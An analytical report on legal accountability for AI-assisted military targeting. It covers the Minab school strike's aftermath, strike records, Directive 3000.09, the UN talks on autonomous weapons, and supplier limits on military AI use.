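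Making states pay compensation regardless of fault could also give them a reason to improve their weapons. Suppose an army's munitions kill ten civilians a year by mistake, and each death costs it $1 million in compensation. A better detector that costs $6 million and halves the deaths would save $5 million a year, so it would pay for itself in little more than a year. If the army owes nothing because it took every precaution the law requires, the detector saves it no compensation.

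Governments already make some payments without admitting liability, but the amounts vary widely. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed on Flight 655, or about $250,000 each, to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. It paid about $6,000 for each death after the Kunduz strike. The Iranian families, unlike the Afghan families, had a government that could sue on their behalf. A fixed scheme would make payments depend less on that kind of influence.

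The main weakness of war torts is that states would have to agree to them, and the states that carry out the most strikes would pay the most. A rich state might also treat compensation as an ordinary cost of war. Payment should therefore not end a criminal inquiry, since a commander who ignored a clear warning would be just as guilty after the state had paid the victims.

### The legal aftermath of Minab

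The error behind the American strike on the school in Minab came from an outdated record, not a machine's unpredictable choice. It should therefore have been easier to trace to people than Sparrow's example, but nine months later nobody had publicly answered for it.

The United Nations fact-finding mission made the fullest legal case in September. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, partly because missiles hit it more than once, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. It also found that the United States had acted recklessly, "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as The Times of Israel's *UN mission* quotes it. That finding didn't require proof that planners knew the building was a school. The murals, school signs and playground were publicly visible before the strike. Truthout reports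 that the mission also relied on statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that dismissed practices meant to protect civilians.

The mission called the attack indiscriminate, although the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. In law, an attack is indiscriminate if it isn't directed at a specific military objective, no matter how accurate the missiles are.

The mission also found that "the US acted wilfully" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). A criminal court would have to find that a particular person acted wilfully. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 didn't order the strike, and those who approved it apparently never saw the analyst's note. The strongest evidence against individuals is CNN's report that senior commanders approved strikes despite alerts about old records. If an alert concerned this building, a prosecutor could argue that whoever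 overrode it knew of the risk. A general notice that many records were old would be much weaker evidence, and the public statements by Trump and Hegseth don't show what anyone knew about the school.

The case against the state is much stronger. The American military had the analyst's note and could have obtained recent images, and failing to use them can breach its duty to verify targets, no matter who was at fault. Even so, the mission used a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. The mission can't start a prosecution, but courts can use its findings, according to the Times of Israel.

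The American government rejected the report. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the United States had left the UN Human Rights Council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. A White House spokeswoman said that only Iran had committed war crimes. Neither reply addressed the outdated record. U.S. Central Command had been more specific about the other strike the mission examined, in Lamerd. It denied attacking the city and said the missile in the footage looked Iranian, which the mission disputed, citing weapons experts.

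### Congress, courts and compensation

In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the Pentagon's findings and a plan to prevent a similar mistake, and gave the administration a week to respond, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth with questions about civilian deaths across the war. Some Republicans were also dissatisfied, including Senator Mike Rounds, who told the Associated Press that Congress hadn't received enough information.

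The Straits Times reports that a provision in the House's defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to hand over its final report within 30 days of completing it. In October, officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon still described it as ongoing. The Pentagon could therefore delay the deadline by not declaring the report finished.

Congress can also hold a defence secretary politically accountable without proving a crime. In September the Republican representative Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that linked the strike to cuts in civilian protection (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). When Hegseth polled top commanders in 2025, all of them said he should keep the civilian-protection programme (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian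 Protection Program, Poll Showed*). That is good evidence that he ignored advice, but command responsibility would also require a crime by subordinates and proof that he knew, or should have known, about it.

In November a court in Tehran heard a claim for damages by the victims' families against the American government, Trump and Israeli leaders. The judge said the defendants had twice received notice and had not appeared, according to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. Any award will be hard to collect unless the court can seize American property in Iran.

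Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), citing Iran's Press TV, reports that Iran says it has also submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. The *Koohi* ruling is a serious obstacle to an American lawsuit. The European cases face a similar obstacle because the International Court of Justice held in 2012 that a state is immune from damages claims in another country's courts over what its armed forces did in war, even if they committed grave crimes.

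Individuals don't have the same protection. Yeni Şafak's *UN mission finds 'reasonable grounds' for US war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission called on other countries to use universal jurisdiction, which means trying war crimes in their own courts wherever the crimes took place. Iran is also considering the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, but Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over events on its territory. That could expose its own officials to prosecution for the killing of protesters, which the mission called a crime against humanity.

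Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission urged full compensation for the victims. The United States has announced no payment to the families and no discipline. It could pay the families without admitting a crime, as the settlement over Flight 655 showed.

### Records an inquiry needs

Investigators can't determine whether software contributed to a strike if nobody recorded its use. Hehir reports that when people asked about AI's role in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it couldn't determine whether AI had been used. Hehir, who campaigns for limits on military AI, doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't tell. Perhaps no log existed, or analysts had copied the software's output into ordinary reports without marking its source. In either case, investigators would struggle to find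 other strikes affected by the same software flaw, and a victim's family could hardly prove that a defective product caused the death.

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Inputs, such as images and database entries, with their dates | Whether the evidence was old or incomplete |
| Model version, settings and threshold | Whether a known flaw applied, and which other targets it may have affected |
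| The recommendation exactly as displayed, including its rank and any warnings | What the reviewer could have known |
| Time spent, and which files the reviewer opened | Whether anyone could have checked the evidence |
| Approval, with the person's name, authority and reasons | Who decided, and whether they had the power to |
| Orders about pace and staffing | Whether commanders left enough time for review |

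The military has to record what a system showed its operators as well as what it detected. Aegis preserved the airliner's altitude, but investigators couldn't recover what the captain's console had displayed, so they couldn't determine what he knew. When the system uses a language model, the military also has to save the model's answer, because the same model can answer the same question differently the next time, and the supplier may have replaced it by then.

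The last row of the table protects operators from taking the blame for failures they had little control over. A log showing that an officer approved a target in 14 seconds makes the officer look careless, but an order to approve 1,000 targets by evening would show that the officer had little time for each one. Time logs can also overstate how long an officer spent reviewing a target, since a file may stay open while the officer is on the phone.

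Storage space is a weak reason not to keep such records. If each target's file takes up 50 megabytes, the files for 1,000 targets a day would take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Long video recordings would need far more space, but the military could keep only the minutes that reviewers relied on, plus enough footage before and after to show what they missed. Secrecy is a more serious objection, because the files could expose intelligence sources, but investigators with security clearances could examine the files and publish an account of who knew what.

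At Minab, records like these could establish whether the alerts about old data reached the people who approved the strike, and whether the school was on the first day's list because of Maven's ranking or a staff member's decision. The investigators, who submitted their findings in April, may already know, but the victims' families don't because the Pentagon controls the release. A disclosure law would work better if its deadline were counted from the date of the strike, because the Pentagon can't change that date afterwards.

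## What do current rules require of human control?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every attack, whatever software helped to plan it, but they don't specify how much of the work a person must do. Governments have tried to settle that through national policies and talks at the United Nations.

### Directive 3000.09

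The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text classifies weapons by who selects the target.

| Category | What the weapon does once activated | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator selected | A drone that follows a launcher its pilot marked on a screen | No |
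| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, but an operator can step in and stop it | Patriot in automatic mode | Yes, with exceptions for defence |
| Autonomous without supervision | Selects and engages targets with no further human action | A munition that searches a valley for launchers after losing its link | Yes |

A specific target group has to be a particular set of objects, such as one formation of tanks, not every tank of a given model. A munition is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it against three launchers parked at a crossroads, but autonomous if the order covers any launcher in the valley.

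During an attack, it can become unclear whether the operator or the software is selecting the targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a swarm sent against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they do, their software must determine which tanks belonged to the formation, although the operator was supposed to have selected the targets.

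Designers of all these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define the phrase. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That reasoning is fair, because a ship's crew may have 11 seconds to stop a missile, while a strike on a building can often wait a week. But the standard is hard to break because it sets no minimum. An officer who approves a strike in 14 seconds and a commander who draws a boundary around a valley before launch could both claim to have met it.

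Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for more instructions. Trained operators must be able to see what the system is doing and how to switch it off. Testers must look for unexpected emergent behaviour, which matters particularly for swarms. But the Pentagon only has to reduce mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and the directive contains no numerical limit.

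An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the head of research in the first review and the head of acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.

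Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks can skip this review if they fire only at equipment such as missiles. Jammers and other systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment can skip it too. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any weapon if the military need is urgent. One provision in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

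Exempting defensive systems from review by senior officials makes sense for Phalanx, which protects one ship at short range. The exemption probably also covers Patriot, which killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's rules on testing and training, and poor training was one of the main causes of the Patriot accidents. But senior officials might have asked a question that the engineers hadn't, such as how often friendly aircraft follow flight paths that look like a missile's.

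Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the review is. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023).

### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year. In early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

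The Pentagon may have met the deadline without saying so publicly. It had approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might contain. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment, but also to ensure that the technology is reliable and controllable. It doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Staff could arguably meet that definition by noticing a mistaken strike afterwards and correcting the software.

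A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could endanger American troops as well as civilians. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by the recommendations of decision-support systems (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

The Pentagon is building an organisation to use more autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to choose its commander by 7 January 2027 and have it working by October.

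### New doctrine and a Senate draft

The April revision of joint targeting doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that people initiate actions. A new chapter on the future foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor them. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the chapter also says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

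The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Its chapter on the future is a forecast and doesn't authorise any weapon. Any weapon it describes would still have to comply with Directive 3000.09. Doctrine matters more for software that only proposes targets, because the directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons. The latest public version of the doctrine dates from 2018.

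A Pentagon official asked about the revision said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That description is stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons after a review. It is also hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot, unless the official didn't count them as AI.

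The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put firmer requirements into law. Its draft of the annual defence act repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and return it to manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

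The supervision requirement would be hard to meet, because nobody can supervise a munition that keeps searching after jamming has cut its link. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an onboard time limit is an adequate substitute. If they decide it isn't, the requirement would rule out the kind of autonomy that jamming has made attractive in Ukraine.

The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. Congress had not yet settled the final act in mid-October, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

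### What did 128 states agree on?

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 trying to agree on what an instrument on autonomous weapons might contain, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group adopted a text on 4 September 2026.

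An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set the target's parameters beforehand, so a commander couldn't take a munition out of the category by limiting its strikes to one valley. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the current definition workable and urged governments not to narrow it. The chair was still suggesting changes to the definition paragraph on 31 August, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

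ThePrint reported in March that the draft also called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Delegates discussed the adopted version the following week, and a transcript appears under the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American delegate called the requirement "control and human judgment". The Italian delegate said that people could exercise it directly or indirectly. Indirect control could include setting a weapon's limits before launch, so the requirement probably doesn't oblige a person to approve each target.

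Several countries regretted what the experts had left out. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama's delegate said the text lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. The French delegate listed other gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Such limits matter most for language-model agents, which can set their own sub-goals.

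The text isn't binding. Its main value is that the United States, Russia and China have accepted both a common description of these weapons and the principle that people must exercise judgement over them. The common description lets governments that disagree about a treaty discuss the same weapons.

### Why the Review Conference didn't start treaty negotiations

In November the member states met in Geneva to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules, and around 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press. Early on 21 November the conference instead gave the talks two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

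Russia argues that existing law covers autonomous weapons. Its delegate said in September that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

The United States also considers existing law sufficient, but its objections in September were more technical. Its delegate wanted more time to work out how the law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review, and suggested that states share their practices voluntarily. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which summarises a Guardian report, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a compromise.

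Supporters of a treaty want a common standard. Austria's delegate warned that different national interpretations could undermine the law. Brazil's ambassador said technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The Red Cross argues that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, unlike a bullet with a known trajectory, and that machines should never make life-and-death decisions.

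Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, as Russia and the United States point out, but it doesn't set a maximum search area or specify whether a munition may look for targets in a town. A treaty on autonomous weapons could settle such questions in advance, though it wouldn't have corrected the record on the school in Minab. Under Russia's approach, by contrast, a state could call almost any arrangement human control, and nobody could show that it was too little.

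Supporters could also write a treaty outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. This would avoid a Russian veto, but Russia and the United States could stay out. South Africa and India have warned against splitting the discussion between forums. A treaty without the main military powers might still influence them, because it could bind their allies and suppliers, but it would not directly restrict the forces most likely to use these weapons.

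### Must a person select each target?

Britain's policy does not rule out weapons whose targets nobody selects individually. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, people can provide this by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand.

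A House of Lords committee criticised this approach in *Proceed with Caution* (2023). It wanted the government to define autonomous weapons and ensure human control throughout the weapons' life. The government declined to adopt a definition, arguing that existing law already prohibited the conduct that worried the committee. At the UN, Britain supports more work within the convention, but Antena 3 lists it among the countries that prefer a non-binding agreement.

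The military case for removing humans from target selection is strongest when an enemy can jam the link between the operator and the weapon. Preset limits can then provide real control, but only if they are tight. The British policy gives no figure for how large a search area can be, although a munition searching 40 square kilometres for a launcher is much riskier than one searching two.

### Can a supplier set the limit?

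Companies can restrict what armed forces do with their software. Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks, wanted to keep them out of fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV, the company argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

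The dispute became public in February 2026, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

NSPM-11 then made the government's position general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

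The government's best argument against letting suppliers limit military use by contract is that elected leaders and military commanders, not software companies, answer for how a country fights. Troops could also die if a supplier switched off a system during a battle. But a company may know better than its customer where its model fails. And because "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed minimum, a contract term may be the only fixed limit on a particular use.

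A limit that the supplier and the military agree on before delivery is less dangerous to troops than a remote off switch, because commanders can plan for it. It is still a weak form of control, because the supplier can't easily see what happens on a classified network and the military can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude with other companies' models.

Anthropic's condition also concerned the last part of the kill chain. Claude reportedly helped Maven suggest and rank hundreds of targets in Iran, which a rule that people make the final decision would have allowed. Requiring every supplier to disclose its test results and known errors might be more useful to the people who review targets. That requirement would still apply if the supplier changed, and it wouldn't give any company a veto.

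### Do the rules miss decision-support systems?

Critics complain that rules on autonomous weapons do not cover the software that chooses targets for people to approve. The table compares what the law of war requires at each step with what Directive 3000.09 and the UN text cover. The UN text is narrower than the directive because it leaves out weapons that attack only targets a person has selected.

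| Step | Law of war | Rules on autonomous weapons | Example outside the weapons rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Feasible checks on the information behind an attack | A detector aboard the weapon | The same detector in the Maven Smart System |
| Fix | Verification that the target is military | Recognition software aboard the weapon | An old database entry that labels a school as a naval base |
| Track | Calling off the attack if the target proves to be civilian | The weapon's own tracker | A program that follows a phone to a family home |
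| Target | Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Software aboard the weapon that selects targets | A program that scores people or ranks buildings for an officer to approve |
| Engage | Cancelling or suspending an unlawful attack | Human judgement, testing, limits on time and area | An approval screen that gives an officer 14 seconds |
| Assess | Investigation of suspected war crimes, and new checks before a second strike | Monitoring of the weapon for failures | A damage program that reports a ruin as intact |

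The complaint is largely correct about the rules written for weapons. If engineers install the same detector in a loitering munition and in a targeting centre, the munition's copy must pass the directive's tests, but the centre's copy probably doesn't have to, although it may nominate far more targets.

Pentagon lawyers might reply that Maven is part of a weapon system when it sends a target straight to a launcher, because the military's dictionary includes related equipment in its definition of a weapon system. The directive doesn't settle this, and Just Security notes that it is also unclear where AI agents that plan operations would fit.

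A system that finds, ranks and attacks targets by itself is an autonomous weapon and needs a senior review. If its designers add an officer who approves each target in a few seconds, it becomes semi-autonomous and is exempt. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this approval may prevent very few mistakes, but adding it removes the review that might have revealed how little it helps.

Decision-support systems are still regulated. The law of war applied fully to the strike on the school in Minab, and the UN fact-finding mission did not need a rule on autonomous weapons to find that the United States had failed to verify the target. Targeting doctrine covers all six steps, and NSPM-11 requires reliability and testing for all AI that national security agencies adopt. But these rules don't specify how much time a reviewer must have, what evidence the reviewer must see, or how many wrong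 targets the review must catch.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but it could require three senior officials to review every map, database and software update that contributes to a strike. They would either delay harmless changes or approve changes without examining them.

A narrower rule could cover software that nominates, scores or ranks targets, but not software that only displays a map. The Pentagon would have to test the software in realistic conditions, show reviewers its error rate and the age of its data, and measure how many planted errors the reviewers catch at the pace commanders expect. If reviewers caught too few, commanders would have to slow down or add staff before using the software for real strikes.
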